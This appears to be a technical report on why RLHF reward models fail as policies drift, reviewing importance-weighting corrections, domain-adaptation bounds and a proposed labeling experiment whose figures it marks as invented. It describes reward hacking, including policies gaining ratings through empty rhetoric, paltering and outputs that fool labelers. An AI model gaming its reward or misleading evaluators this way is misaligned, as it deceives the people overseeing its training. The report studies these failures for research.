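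More recent work supports this but doesn't establish how common such errors are. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. The share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating rose to more than 80%. On one benchmark, Marketplace, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead) also became more frequent. Because the ratings went up, new ratings from the same evaluators would not have corrected this.

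In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether annotators always have a preference to report. In two datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistency was systematic and leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. The labels for those prompts therefore depended on which annotators the developers kept, though this does not establish that the remaining annotators were right.

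### What a gold model hides

Much of the evidence that fresh labels work, including the results from D2PO and from Wolf and colleagues, comes from experiments in which a program or another network judges the outputs. In these experiments the judge is correct by definition, so a policy that learned to get higher scores from it with empty rhetoric would count as better.

Tien and colleagues deliberately added mistakes with a simulated user who preferred the worse of two attempts in fewer than 3% of pairs. Held-out accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse, and collecting more comparisons from this user appeared to make them worse still. These errors occurred by chance and were most likely when two attempts were nearly equal. The experiment therefore did not test the pattern that matters most for human labels, in which errors become more frequent as the policy finds outputs that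 fool the labeler.

A gold model may also be an unusually easy target to learn. It always labels a given comparison the same way, whereas people often disagree, as even the researchers in Ziegler's summarization study did. It is also a neural network, often trained in much the same way as the model imitating it. For the happy-tone task, Ziegler and colleagues tried using a classifier trained on product reviews as a stand-in for people. A policy trained with 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's labels scored nearly as well on the classifier as one trained directly on its scores. But in 77% of cases, people preferred a policy trained on just 5,000 human comparisons to one optimized against the classifier.

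Experimenters usually make the gold model much larger than the reward models trained to imitate it, and Wolf's was 100 times the size of the smaller ones. This makes the gold model harder to copy, but its scores may be no closer to human judgement. In Singhal and colleagues' chat experiments, D2PO improved the reward it was trained towards, whether GPT-4 or another reward model supplied the labels. They also tested the policies on AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark that compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. When GPT-4 had supplied the labels, the D2PO policy won 8.3% of comparisons and the alternative won 6.4%, but when the reward model had supplied them, D2PO won 6.3% and the alternative won 10.4%.

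An artificial target can be difficult, as the scratching task shows. But with a gold model, every error that remains after retraining comes from fit, coverage or capacity, not from wrong labels. The results therefore probably overstate how much of a reward model's error fresh human labels would remove. They may also make label-free methods look better than they would with human labels, because those methods depend on the old labels being correct.

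### An experiment that would apportion the error

Researchers could measure how much of a reward model's error is of each kind by adapting the model in several ways to the same policy outputs and testing every version on the same human comparisons. They would first train a reward model on human comparisons of the starting model's outputs, optimize a policy against it until quality began to fall, and freeze both. People would then compare pairs of the policy's outputs. Some of these comparisons would form a test set, on prompts that no version had trained on, and the rest would provide new labels.

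The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Version of the reward model | Accuracy on the human test set |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58% |
| Old labels, reweighted towards the policy's outputs | 61% |
| Pseudo-labels on the policy's outputs | 59% |
| 5,000 more labels on the starting model's outputs | 60% |
| 5,000 fresh labels on the policy's outputs | 69% |
| The same fresh labels, with a larger network | 71% |

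Reweighting uses no new judgements, so its three-point gain must come from reducing fit error. Fresh labels add another eight points. The comparison with 5,000 more labels on old outputs suggests that little of this further gain comes from simply having more data, so most of it comes from reducing coverage error. The larger network gains two points, which suggests that there is also some capacity error.

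Three points is a minimum for fit error, because reweighting may miss a correction that the old labels do contain. Importance weights for long responses can vary so much that a few pairs dominate the loss. Off-policy corrected reward modeling is one attempt to make such weights usable. Pseudo-labels also add no human judgements, so a gain from them would have to come from the old labels, the network's pretraining or an assumption built into the method. The gain would count only if it appeared on the human test set, because agreement with the pseudo-labels does not measure human preference.

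Researchers should also vary the number of fresh labels, *k*. If 300 fresh labels raised the unchanged model's accuracy from 58% to 61%, reweighting would have saved the cost of 300 labels. If accuracy were still rising at 5,000 labels, the coverage error would be larger than eight points.

No reward model can reach 100% accuracy, because annotators disagree. If annotators pick the more popular response in each pair 80% of the time, two of them will agree on 68% of pairs, but a reward model that always predicts the popular choice will be right on 80%. Treating the agreement rate as the maximum accuracy would therefore hide errors that could still be repaired.

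The test set can't reveal errors in its own labels. If annotators overrate confident but wrong answers, any version of the reward model that learns to do the same gains accuracy on the test set. To detect such errors, a panel of experts with no time limit would have to judge some of the test pairs again. If new labels brought the reward model closer to the ordinary annotators but further from the panel, the labels would be at fault, and buying more from the same source would do harm.

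Existing studies supply parts of this design. D2PO uses the frozen reward model and fresh labels, but its experiments had no human judges. Ziegler and colleagues used human labels, with equal totals, but compared only the finished policies. At around 60% accuracy, a test set of 2,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and because every version is tested on the same pairs, differences of around three points should be detectable. The test set and the two sets of 5,000 labels add up to 12,000 human comparisons before the panel's work. That is a fifth of what Ziegler and colleagues used to train one summarization policy, so the full design would not be especially expensive.

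## What can reweighting the existing labels correct?

In the length example, reweighting the existing comparisons was enough to reverse a wrong slope. But language model responses differ in far more than length, and a policy can move so far from its starting model that hardly any of the old comparisons resemble what it now writes.

Ackermann and colleagues applied the idea to RLHF and called it off-policy corrected reward modeling. In reinforcement learning, off-policy data come from a different policy, which here is the starting model that wrote the responses people compared.

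### How the correction works

Suppose one kind of comparison makes up 1% of the labeled data but would make up 10% of comparisons between the current policy's outputs. Counting each such comparison ten times gives it roughly the influence it should have. The importance weight makes this adjustment for each pair. For a prompt *x* with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, it is

$$w = \frac{P(x)\,\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{P(x)\,\rho(y_w \mid x)\,\rho(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)\,\rho(y_l \mid x)}$$

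where π is the current policy and ρ the starting model. The prompts come from the same source in both cases, so P(*x*) cancels. The label term cancels because people would judge a given pair of responses in the same way whichever model wrote it, which is the covariate-shift assumption again. If the policy has made the winner three times as probable and the loser half as probable, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. It would get the same weight if the annotator had picked the other response, so a mistaken judgement counts for exactly as much as a correct one would have.

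In most applications, the ratio of probabilities is hard to estimate. Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, list this among the main weaknesses of importance weighting when the inputs have many dimensions. Language models largely avoid the problem because they assign an exact probability to any text. To compute the ratio, however, developers need access to the model that wrote the labeled responses, which Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Many preference datasets mix responses from several models, some of them unknown.

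The correct weights change with every update to the policy, so in theory developers should retrain the reward model after each one. That would be far too slow, and the method works in stages instead:

1. Train the reward model on the labeled pairs. The policy is still the starting model, so every weight is 1.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 of its own responses.
3. Compute the probability of every labeled response under the current policy and the starting model, and retrain the reward model on the same labels with the resulting weights.
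4. Reset PPO's optimizer and its value network, which predicts how high a response will score. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and return to step 2.

The new reference substantially affects the results. After retraining, the reward model should be most accurate around the current policy instead of the starting model, so the penalty now keeps the policy near that region. But moving the reference also resets the penalty to zero at the start of each stage, so the policy can move further in total.

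The procedure adds fairly little training time. With a 1-billion-parameter policy on eight A100 GPUs, computing the weights took about 10 minutes per stage and retraining took 42. A three-stage run took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO.

### What the weighted fit converges to

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the weighted fit. Let $L_\pi(\theta)$ be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on comparisons of the current policy's outputs. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the result of the weighted fit to *N* comparisons, and $\theta^*$ the parameters with the lowest possible $L_\pi$. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

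$$L_\pi(\tilde\theta) - L_\pi(\theta^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F}) + W C \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

The weights are at most *W*, and the loss on a single comparison is at most *C*. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F})$ measures how well the network can fit random labels on *N* pairs. Both terms on the right shrink to zero as *N* grows, so with enough comparisons the weighted fit does as well as $\theta^*$ on the policy's outputs.

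But $\theta^*$ is only the reward model that best predicts annotators' choices among those the network can represent. It still has capacity errors, and it still has label errors because if annotators overrate confident answers, so does $\theta^*$. Coverage errors disappear only because *N* goes to infinity. An unlimited dataset contains every kind of response that the starting model can produce, so in the limit every coverage error becomes a fit error.

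With a real dataset, the bound is informative only if *W* is small enough. The language-model experiments used 278,496 labeled pairs. With δ at 0.05, the square root is about 0.005, so the second term alone exceeds *C* once *W* passes 194. The left side can never exceed *C*, so the bound is uninformative for any larger *W*. A pair has a weight of 194 when each of its responses has become 14 times as probable, which is a small change for a response of many tokens.

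The paper also derives an upper bound on the advantage of the weighted fit over the unweighted one. This bound does not vanish as *N* grows, so weighting may have a lasting advantage, but an upper bound cannot prove that it does. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that removing the inconsistency in the reward model does not guarantee that RLHF will converge to an optimal policy.

### When weights make a difference

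With unlimited data, weights matter only if the model cannot fit the true function. *General regularization in covariate shift adaptation* (Nguyen, Pereverzyev and Zellinger, 2023) explains why for squared error. Under covariate shift, the same function minimizes the average error on both the old and new distributions. A model that can represent this function will therefore learn it from the old data without reweighting, provided those data cover the new inputs.

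Weill and Wang distinguish two cases for models with a fixed set of parameters. If the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters is exactly right, the ordinary fit is already asymptotically efficient on the new distribution, so adaptation is unnecessary. If the model is misspecified, the ordinary fit is biased on the new distribution. The standard remedy is importance weighting, which they trace to Shimodaira (2000). The same reasoning applies to the Bradley–Terry loss, as the straight-line reward model in the length example illustrated.

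Flexible models need regularization to generalize from finite data. Weill and Wang point out that developers usually choose the regularization strength by testing on the old distribution, so it may be unsuitable for regions where old data are scarce and new inputs are common. Some adaptation can then help even if the model could represent the truth.

Reweighting may also have little lasting effect on large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton, in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), found that weights influence a network early in training but that the effect fades as training continues. A network that can fit all its labels can push every loss towards zero whatever the weights are, so the weights affect the speed of learning more than the result. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the effect. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues later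 argued in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) that the problem is caused by the loss function, not the size of the network. Losses with exponential tails, such as the logistic loss, eventually cancel the effect of the weights, while losses with heavier tails preserve it.

The Bradley–Terry loss is a logistic loss, so the problem could affect reward models. It probably affects them less than it affects image classifiers, because annotators contradict one another and a reward model cannot fit every label without memorizing its data. Still, the case for weighting is strongest for small reward models. In large ones, weighting may add variance with little benefit.

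### Positive probability and finite datasets

The last layer of a language model (a softmax) gives every possible response a probability above zero, so Ackermann and colleagues can always define the weights. But their dataset shows that this guarantees little.

Suppose the starting model writes a certain type of response once in 100 million draws. The 278,496 labeled pairs contain 556,992 responses, so the expected number of this type is about 0.006. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that when the expected number is *c*, the chance of seeing none is about $e^{-c}$, which here is 99.4%. To rank two responses of this type, a reward model would need comparisons between them, and the expected number of those is about $3 \times 10^{-11}$. Reweighting can't help when the data contains no such comparisons.

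A policy can reach such responses without moving especially far from the starting model. If it produced only this type of response and kept the starting model's relative probabilities among those responses, its KL divergence from the starting model would be ln(10⁸), or 18.4 nats.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that weighting in general needs about $e^{D}$ samples, where *D* is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. Somewhat more samples than this are enough for an accurate estimate, and somewhat fewer can fail badly. The size of this margin depends on how much the log weight varies among draws from the new distribution, so the threshold is sharp only if the log weights cluster around their mean.

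For language models, the exponent grows quickly because divergence accumulates over tokens. If a policy's tokens are typically 22% more probable than under the starting model, the policy has moved 0.2 nats per token, or 20 nats over a response of 100 tokens. A comparison needs two responses, which doubles the figure to 40 nats, so the required number of labeled pairs is $e^{40}$, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. By the same calculation, 278,496 pairs are enough for 12.5 nats per pair, or 6.3 per response, which is roughly the distance that best-of-1,000 sampling covers. The charts in Ackermann and colleagues' paper show policies tens of nats from the starting model.

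Reweighting fails here because the starting model almost never produces pairs with large weights. In the 40-nat case, a typical pair from the policy has a log weight of about 40. The chance that even one of the 278,496 labeled pairs has a log weight above 26 is at most about one in a million, by a bound that Chatterjee and Diaconis use. Reweighting would emphasize the labeled pairs that look most like the policy's outputs, but none of them would look much like a typical output. Beh and colleagues sharpen the result by showing that the estimate converges if and only if the weight of a typical draw from the new distribution becomes negligible compared with the number of samples. In this example, that weight is nearly a trillion times the number of samples.

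Developers may not notice the failure by looking at the weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the variance of the sampled weights to judge convergence, because they consider it inherently unreliable. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives a similar exponential requirement and proposes an effective sample size, which divides the number of samples, *N*, by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalized weights and equal weights. It is close to 1 when one pair dominates and equals *N* when all the weights are equal. A low value clearly indicates a problem, but a high value is weaker evidence that there is none, because the calculation leaves out pairs missing from the dataset.

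These results may be too pessimistic for reward models. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the sample size is necessary by considering the worst function one might want to average, but a reward model may need a much smaller sample. If length were all that mattered, developers could weight each pair by how much more common its lengths had become and ignore the exact wording. The divergence between two distributions of length is never larger than the divergence between the distributions of whole responses, and is usually far smaller. A few hundred long answers could then correct the reward model even if the policy had never been likely to write any of them word for word. But it is hard to know which features matter. Weights based on length alone would miss an error about sycophancy, and the exact weights, which cover every feature, need more data than anyone could collect.

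### Results with language models

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, which labeled the training pairs and judged the finished policies. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests in at most 106 tokens. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's response above a reference response from the dataset. DPO trains on the labeled pairs directly, without a reward model.

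| Task and policy | DPO | PPO | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

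The corrected method beat PPO in every row, by 9 to 28 points on summaries after three stages and by about 3 points on chat. (The 6.9-billion-parameter policy used GRPO, a relative of PPO, both with and without the correction.) The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the corrected method after three stages, so the gain in that row is unlikely to be chance. Every other row is a single run. The method also beat a rerun of a pseudo-labelling method.

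The comparison included another way of reweighting old labels, Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by the current policy's probability of the two responses. WPO does not divide by the starting model's probability, so bland responses that both models frequently write get large weights even though their probability has not changed. Ackermann and colleagues show that the weights are correct only if the starting model was equally likely to write every response. WPO beat DPO in three of the six settings and lost in the other three.

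### The size of the weights

A gain over PPO does not show that the weights caused it. Exact importance weights would have been unusable in these experiments, for the reasons above, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising each one to the power η = 0.001. They also replaced the starting model's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% starting model and 10% current policy. They acknowledge that flattening adds some bias, which they accept to reduce variance.

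An exponent of 0.001 removes almost all of the weighting. If the policy had made both responses in a pair $e^{80}$ times as probable, the log weight would be 160 nats, and with exact weights this pair would count as much as about 3 × 10⁶⁹ ordinary pairs. The exponent flattens that weight to $e^{0.16}$, or about 1.17. By the paper's formula, the mixture lowers it further by capping the ratio at 10 before flattening. No pair's weight could then exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002, whereas the length example needed a weight above 19.

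Large positive log weights would rarely occur anyway. The probability that any of the 278,496 labeled pairs has a log weight above 20 is below 0.1%. Large negative log weights are common because the starting model produced many responses that the policy no longer produces. A pair with a log weight of −160 has an exact weight of practically zero but a flattened weight of 0.85. In practice, the method slightly discounts comparisons between responses that the policy no longer produces.

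Flattening also changes the distribution the theorem applies to. The weighted fit now converges to the best reward model for a distribution proportional to $\rho^{1-\eta}\pi^{\eta}$, which lies between the starting model and the policy. If the policy is optimal for a penalty strength β of 0.05 and η is 0.001, this distribution is optimal for β = 0.05/0.001, or 50. A policy trained with a penalty that strong would barely differ from the starting model.

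Ackermann and colleagues suggest that their exponent roughly takes a geometric mean of the ratios for the 106 tokens in a chat answer. However, a geometric mean over 106 tokens would need an exponent of about 0.009, nine times as large as theirs. They also tested larger exponents in single two-stage runs on summaries. The middle column of this table is calculated from the formula.

| Exponent η | How much more a pair counts than one with a log weight 160 nats lower | Win rate |
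|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.17 times | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.6 times | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 5 times | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 122 times | 72.2% |
| PPO, no correction | – | 64.4% |

Adding the mixture to the first row gave 74.4%. The win rate shows no trend as the strength of the weighting varies by a factor of a hundred. All four settings beat PPO, but they also all use the new KL reference and the resets. The simplest reading is that these two changes contributed most of the gain, although a weighting effect of a few points could go undetected with only one run per setting.

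The need to control variance does not by itself justify an exponent as small as 0.001. If log weights are normally distributed, raising the weights to the power η multiplies the KL divergence they must correct for by η². The dataset could then support an exponent of at most about 0.56 for a policy 20 nats from its starting model, and about 0.28 for a policy 80 nats away. Safe values would be lower, because the estimate only begins to work at these thresholds. Still, exponents between 0.03 and these limits, where reweighting might substantially affect the reward model, have not been tested.

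The clearest evidence that the weights themselves help is still Ackermann and colleagues' toy problem with points on a square, which used exact weights and measured the reward model's accuracy directly. But that problem has two dimensions and a broad starting distribution, so the labeled points cover where the policy moves.

### Other explanations for the gain

An ablation on summaries, again with single runs of the 1-billion-parameter policy, separates the effects of some components. Ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, and resetting the value network and optimizer raised this to 60.0%. Moving the KL reference, with the original reward model and no importance weights, gave 67.5%. The full method gave 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. The moved reference therefore accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points that the full method gained over three stages.

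The other 4.2 points are within the variation between experiments in the same paper. The PPO baseline is 59.6% in this experiment and 64.4% in the comparison of exponents, and the two-stage method is 68.6% and 74.4%. More stages still helped, with 74.9% after five.

Moving the reference weakens the penalty, so Ackermann and colleagues tested whether PPO would do as well with a smaller β. They tried five values from 0.05 down to 0.001. Some of the smaller values improved the gold score, but none matched the full method, either in the best score or in the score at a given KL divergence. This is good evidence that the method does more than weaken the penalty. If training always reached the ideal policy, moving the reference with a fixed reward model *r* would be equivalent to lowering β. The ideal policy after one stage is proportional to ρ·exp(*r*/β). Using it as the reference for a second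 stage gives ρ·exp(2*r*/β), and a third gives ρ·exp(3*r*/β), which a single stage with a third of the penalty would also reach. Real training stops short of the ideal, and a sequence of short moves apparently reaches a better policy than one long move. But the sweep compares PPO with the full method, so it does not separate the effect of the weights from the effect of moving the reference.

The same algebra suggests another source for the remaining points. When the reward model changes between stages, the ideal final policy is proportional to

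$$\rho \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1 + r_2 + r_3}{\beta}\right)$$

which is the ideal policy for the average of the three reward models with a third of the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite several papers in which training against an ensemble of reward models led to better policies. Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes, since a response that exploits one of them may not fool the others. Reward models trained on the same labels usually differ somewhat, for instance because they see the examples in a different order. The method could therefore gain from repeated retraining even if every weight were 1.

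The paper's other checks do not show which of these explanations is right. One check replaced the gold reward model with GPT-4.1 nano, a small general-purpose language model. The win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 62.9% with two stages and 70.4% with three, so the gain does not depend on one particular gold reward model. But GPT-4.1 nano both labeled the training pairs and judged the results, and the test did not include the moved reference on its own. The method also kept its advantage over PPO with datasets as small as 25,000 pairs. Near-equal weights would easily explain this, whereas exact weights should become much less reliable with less data.

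Ackermann and colleagues found that retraining after every 10,000 responses did considerably worse than after every 100,000. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, because retraining more often should help if outdated weights are the main problem. They suspect the cause is the value network, which is inaccurate for a while after each reset. That explanation is plausible, but it would mean that the quality of PPO's updates mattered more in these runs than how closely the reward model followed the policy.

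None of the ablations retrains the reward model with equal weights while keeping everything else the same. The retraining would take only about 42 minutes per stage. If such a run also reached about 72%, the weights would have contributed nothing measurable, and if it stayed near 67.5%, they would account for the remaining gain. The baselines vary enough that each version would need several runs. A more direct test would check how often each reward model agrees with the gold model on pairs of the current policy's responses, as in the toy problem. The gold model can label those pairs with very little compute, and the comparison would measure the correction itself instead of a policy that several other changes have also improved.

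## Can unlabeled outputs decide between reward functions that fit the labels equally well?

If two reward functions fit every existing comparison equally well, reweighting the comparisons leaves them tied. Unlabeled outputs from the policy, even millions of them, can't determine which function is right without further assumptions. There is a short proof of this, and most of the disagreement is about which assumptions are reasonable for language models.

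### Four types of answer

Suppose that answers are either good or bad, and either formatted with headings and bullet points or written as plain text. People have compared 10,000 pairs. Every pair had a good formatted answer and a bad plain one, and people always chose the good formatted answer. Two simple reward functions fit these choices:

| Answer | Score if the function rewards quality | Score if it rewards formatting |
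|---|---|---|
| Good, formatted | 1 | 1 |
| Good, plain | 1 | 0 |
| Bad, formatted | 0 | 1 |
| Bad, plain | 0 | 0 |

Both functions score the winner of every labeled pair one point above the loser, so both have a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.31 on every pair. Any mixture that gives *w* points for quality and 1 − *w* for formatting has the same loss. Training will settle on one of these functions for reasons unrelated to human preference, such as which feature the network learns sooner.

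If the reward model learns to reward formatting, the policy will learn to add headings and bullet points, which is easier than learning to be right. Many of its outputs will then be formatted but bad. If developers collect a million of these, the quality function will give each one 0 and the formatting function will give each one 1. Nothing in the collection contradicts either score, and adding more unlabeled outputs wouldn't change that. Developers can tell from the outputs that the reward model favours formatting, but not whether people do.

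One human comparison between a good plain answer and a bad formatted one breaks the tie, because the two functions predict opposite choices. If people follow the true reward 90% of the time, a single comparison moves even odds to 9 to 1, and three that agree move them to 729 to 1. Comparing a good plain answer with a bad plain one is less informative. The formatting function predicts a coin flip for that pair, so a choice of the good answer moves even odds only to 1.8 to 1.

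### The two-world proof

The same reasoning applies to any two reward functions that fit the labels equally well. Let *D* be the set of pairs of policy outputs that they rank in opposite orders. Imagine two worlds. In one, the true reward is the first function, and in the other it is the second. Developers have the same labels and the same unlabeled outputs in both worlds, so any method that uses only these returns the same ranking in both. Each pair in *D* is then ranked correctly in exactly one world. If err₁ and err₂ are the shares of *D* that the method gets wrong in each world,

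$$\text{err}_1 + \text{err}_2 = 1$$

If the two worlds are equally likely, the method averages 50% error on *D*, the same as flipping a coin. Randomizing the method doesn't help, because the equation holds for every outcome of the random draws. If *D* makes up 30% of the pairs the policy produces, the average error over all of them is at least 15%.

Developers can do better if they have reason to think one world is more likely. If the quality function is right with probability 0.9, always following it gives an expected error of 10% on *D*. Unlabeled outputs can help only if they change that probability or help a method use existing knowledge that it has not yet applied.

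### The domain-adaptation bound

Learning theorists have studied a similar problem under the name of domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one distribution has to work on another. The best-known result is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It bounds the error rate of a classifier *h* on the new (target) distribution *T*:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\big]$$

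For a reward model, *h* predicts which response in a pair people will prefer, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is how often *h* is wrong on pairs from the labeled (source) distribution *S*. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of functions the network can represent. Any two of these functions disagree at some rate on inputs from *S* and at some rate on new inputs. The divergence *d* is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair of functions in $\mathcal{H}$.

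The joint error λ is the smallest total error that any single function makes on both distributions. It is large if the network lacks the capacity to represent a function that is accurate on both. It is also large if the old labels follow a different rule from the one that matters on the new inputs, which the theorem allows.

To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the function with the smallest joint error. On new inputs, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree on new inputs exceeds the rate on old inputs by at most half of *d*. On old inputs, that rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these up gives the bound.

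The bound applies to both examples in this report. In the length example, the reward model can only learn that longer answers always win or that shorter ones always do. It learned that longer ones win, and the policy now writes only long answers. Among these, people prefer the shorter answer in each pair. In the four-type example, the reward model learned to reward formatting but people care about quality, and each of the policy's pairs contains a good plain answer and a bad formatted one.

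| | Length example | Four types of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error on labeled pairs | 0.05 | 0 |
| Half the divergence | 0 | 1 |
| Joint error λ | 0.95 | 0 |
| Bound on the error on the policy's pairs | 1 | 1 |
| Actual error on the policy's pairs | 1 | 1 |

In the length example, the two available functions disagree on every pair, whether labeled or from the policy, so the divergence is zero. The joint error is 0.95 because the function that is right about the long pairs is wrong about 95% of the labeled ones. With four types of answer, the two functions agree on every labeled pair and disagree on every pair from the policy, so half the divergence is 1, its maximum. The joint error is zero because the quality function is right about every pair.

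Reweighting worked in the length example despite a large λ, because the reward model had to be right only about the policy's outputs, not about both distributions at once. Ben-David and colleagues' conclusion that, when λ is large, training only on the old distribution cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the new one is therefore too pessimistic for this example. A small λ also doesn't guarantee that training will find a good classifier. With four types of answer, the network can represent a function that is right everywhere, but the labels don't favor it over other functions that fit them equally well.

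In this theory, developers can use unlabeled outputs to estimate the divergence. They train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and calculate the divergence from its error. With finite samples, the bound has an extra term that depends on the number of unlabeled examples and on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of functions is. With 100,000 unlabeled examples from each distribution, 95% confidence and a VC dimension of 10, this term is about 0.2. With a VC dimension of 1,000, it is about 2, which makes the bound useless. More unlabeled outputs shrink this term but don't change λ, which depends on how people would judge the new outputs.

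In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) found a similar term in most of the bounds they reviewed. They describe it as a measure of how hard the adaptation problem is to begin with, and note that estimating it usually requires some labels from the new distribution. A developer with only unlabeled outputs can therefore measure how far the policy has moved, but usually can't tell whether the bound is useful.

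The divergence can also be large when adaptation is easy. If half of the labeled pairs had compared good plain answers with bad formatted ones, only one of the two functions would have fit the labels. Half the divergence would still be 0.5, because the functions would disagree on half of the old pairs and on all of the new ones. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* similarly says that penalizing the distance between distributions is often wasteful, and proposes a bound based on how well the labeled data cover the new inputs.

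### What covariate shift adds

Covariate shift holds in reward modeling, an advantage that the bound does not use. One could reasonably expect this advantage to make up for a large divergence or a large joint error.

Ben-David and colleagues proved that unlabeled data does not make up for a large divergence or a large joint error. One of their impossibility theorems covers cases where the joint error is as small as we like, and the other covers cases where the divergence is. In both, for any learning method and any number of labeled and unlabeled examples, there is a labeling rule, the same for old and new inputs, under which the method has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of the new inputs wrong.

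The proof combines two worlds with the odd and even points described earlier, for which covariate shift holds. The old inputs have the same labels in both worlds, but the new inputs all have one label in one world and the opposite label in the other, so any method's errors across the two worlds again add up to 1. The example with four types of answer is a small instance of the theorem about joint error.

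A small divergence and a small joint error together guarantee success, but the guarantee already holds for an ordinary fit to the old labels, which ignores the unlabeled data. Developers therefore don't need an adaptation method in this case. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the covariate shift assumption is redundant when both conditions hold.

*On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation* (Zellinger, Moser and Saminger-Platz, 2020) shows how much any classifier's error rate can differ between two distributions that share a labeling rule. The largest possible difference is half the L1 distance between the distributions (the total difference between their probabilities). Suppose the policy now produces only pairs of a kind that made up 0.1% of the labeled distribution. Half the L1 distance is then 0.999, so accuracy on the old pairs guarantees almost nothing about accuracy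 on the new ones.

These are worst-case results, and the labeling rules that achieve the worst case can be very unlike human preferences, for example by alternating between neighbouring points on a line. But the two-world proof applies equally to two ordinary preferences, one for quality and one for formatting.

### Small errors and large losses

If two classifiers fit the labels equally well and differ only on rare inputs, choosing the worse one causes few errors. The choice between reward functions can matter more, because training a policy on the scores makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score highly by mistake.

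*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) compares a reward model's average error on its data distribution with the regret of the policy trained with that model. Regret is how much less true reward the policy gets than the best possible policy. The paper proves that a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of average error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model meets that level and still leads to a policy with high regret. Regularization such as the KL penalty does not remove the problem.

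For example, suppose the starting model writes a certain type of bad answer once in 1,000 responses. The true reward of this type is one point below that of every other answer, but the reward model scores it one point above them and makes no other mistakes. Its average error is only 0.002 points. With the penalty strength β at 0.05, the ideal policy for these scores multiplies the starting model's odds of writing a bad answer by exp(1/0.05), or about 485 million, so nearly all of its answers are bad.

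If the bad type were a thousand times rarer, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the ideal policy would still favour bad answers by about 485 to 1. Only a very small average error can rule out a mistake this large on a type this rare. Two reward functions that fit the labels equally well can differ on this kind of answer, and the choice between them then determines most of what the policy writes.

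### Where the outputs come from

The two-world proof assumes that the unlabeled data are the same in both worlds, which is questionable in many applications. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of adapting a spam filter to a new user. The user's unlabeled mail comes from outside the training process and may contain clues to what that person considers spam. For instance, a folder full of newsletters might suggest that the user signed up for them.

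Policy outputs contain no such clues, because developers compute them. Training takes the labels *L*, the pretrained model *M*, the prompts *X* and some random numbers, and produces a reward model, a policy and finally the outputs *U*. Apart from the random numbers, which have nothing to do with human preference, *U* depends only on *L*, *M* and *X*. If *r*\* is the true reward, it follows that

$$P(r^* \mid L, M, X, U) = P(r^* \mid L, M, X)$$

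Someone who already has the labels, the pretrained model and the prompts learns nothing more about the true reward from the outputs, because they could generate the outputs themselves without further human input. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, the result in information theory that computation on data cannot add information about its source.

In the example with four types of answer, seeing the million formatted but bad outputs does not change developers' estimate of the probability that people care about quality. Label-free adaptation of a reward model is therefore harder to justify than ordinary domain adaptation, where the unlabeled inputs at least come from a new source.

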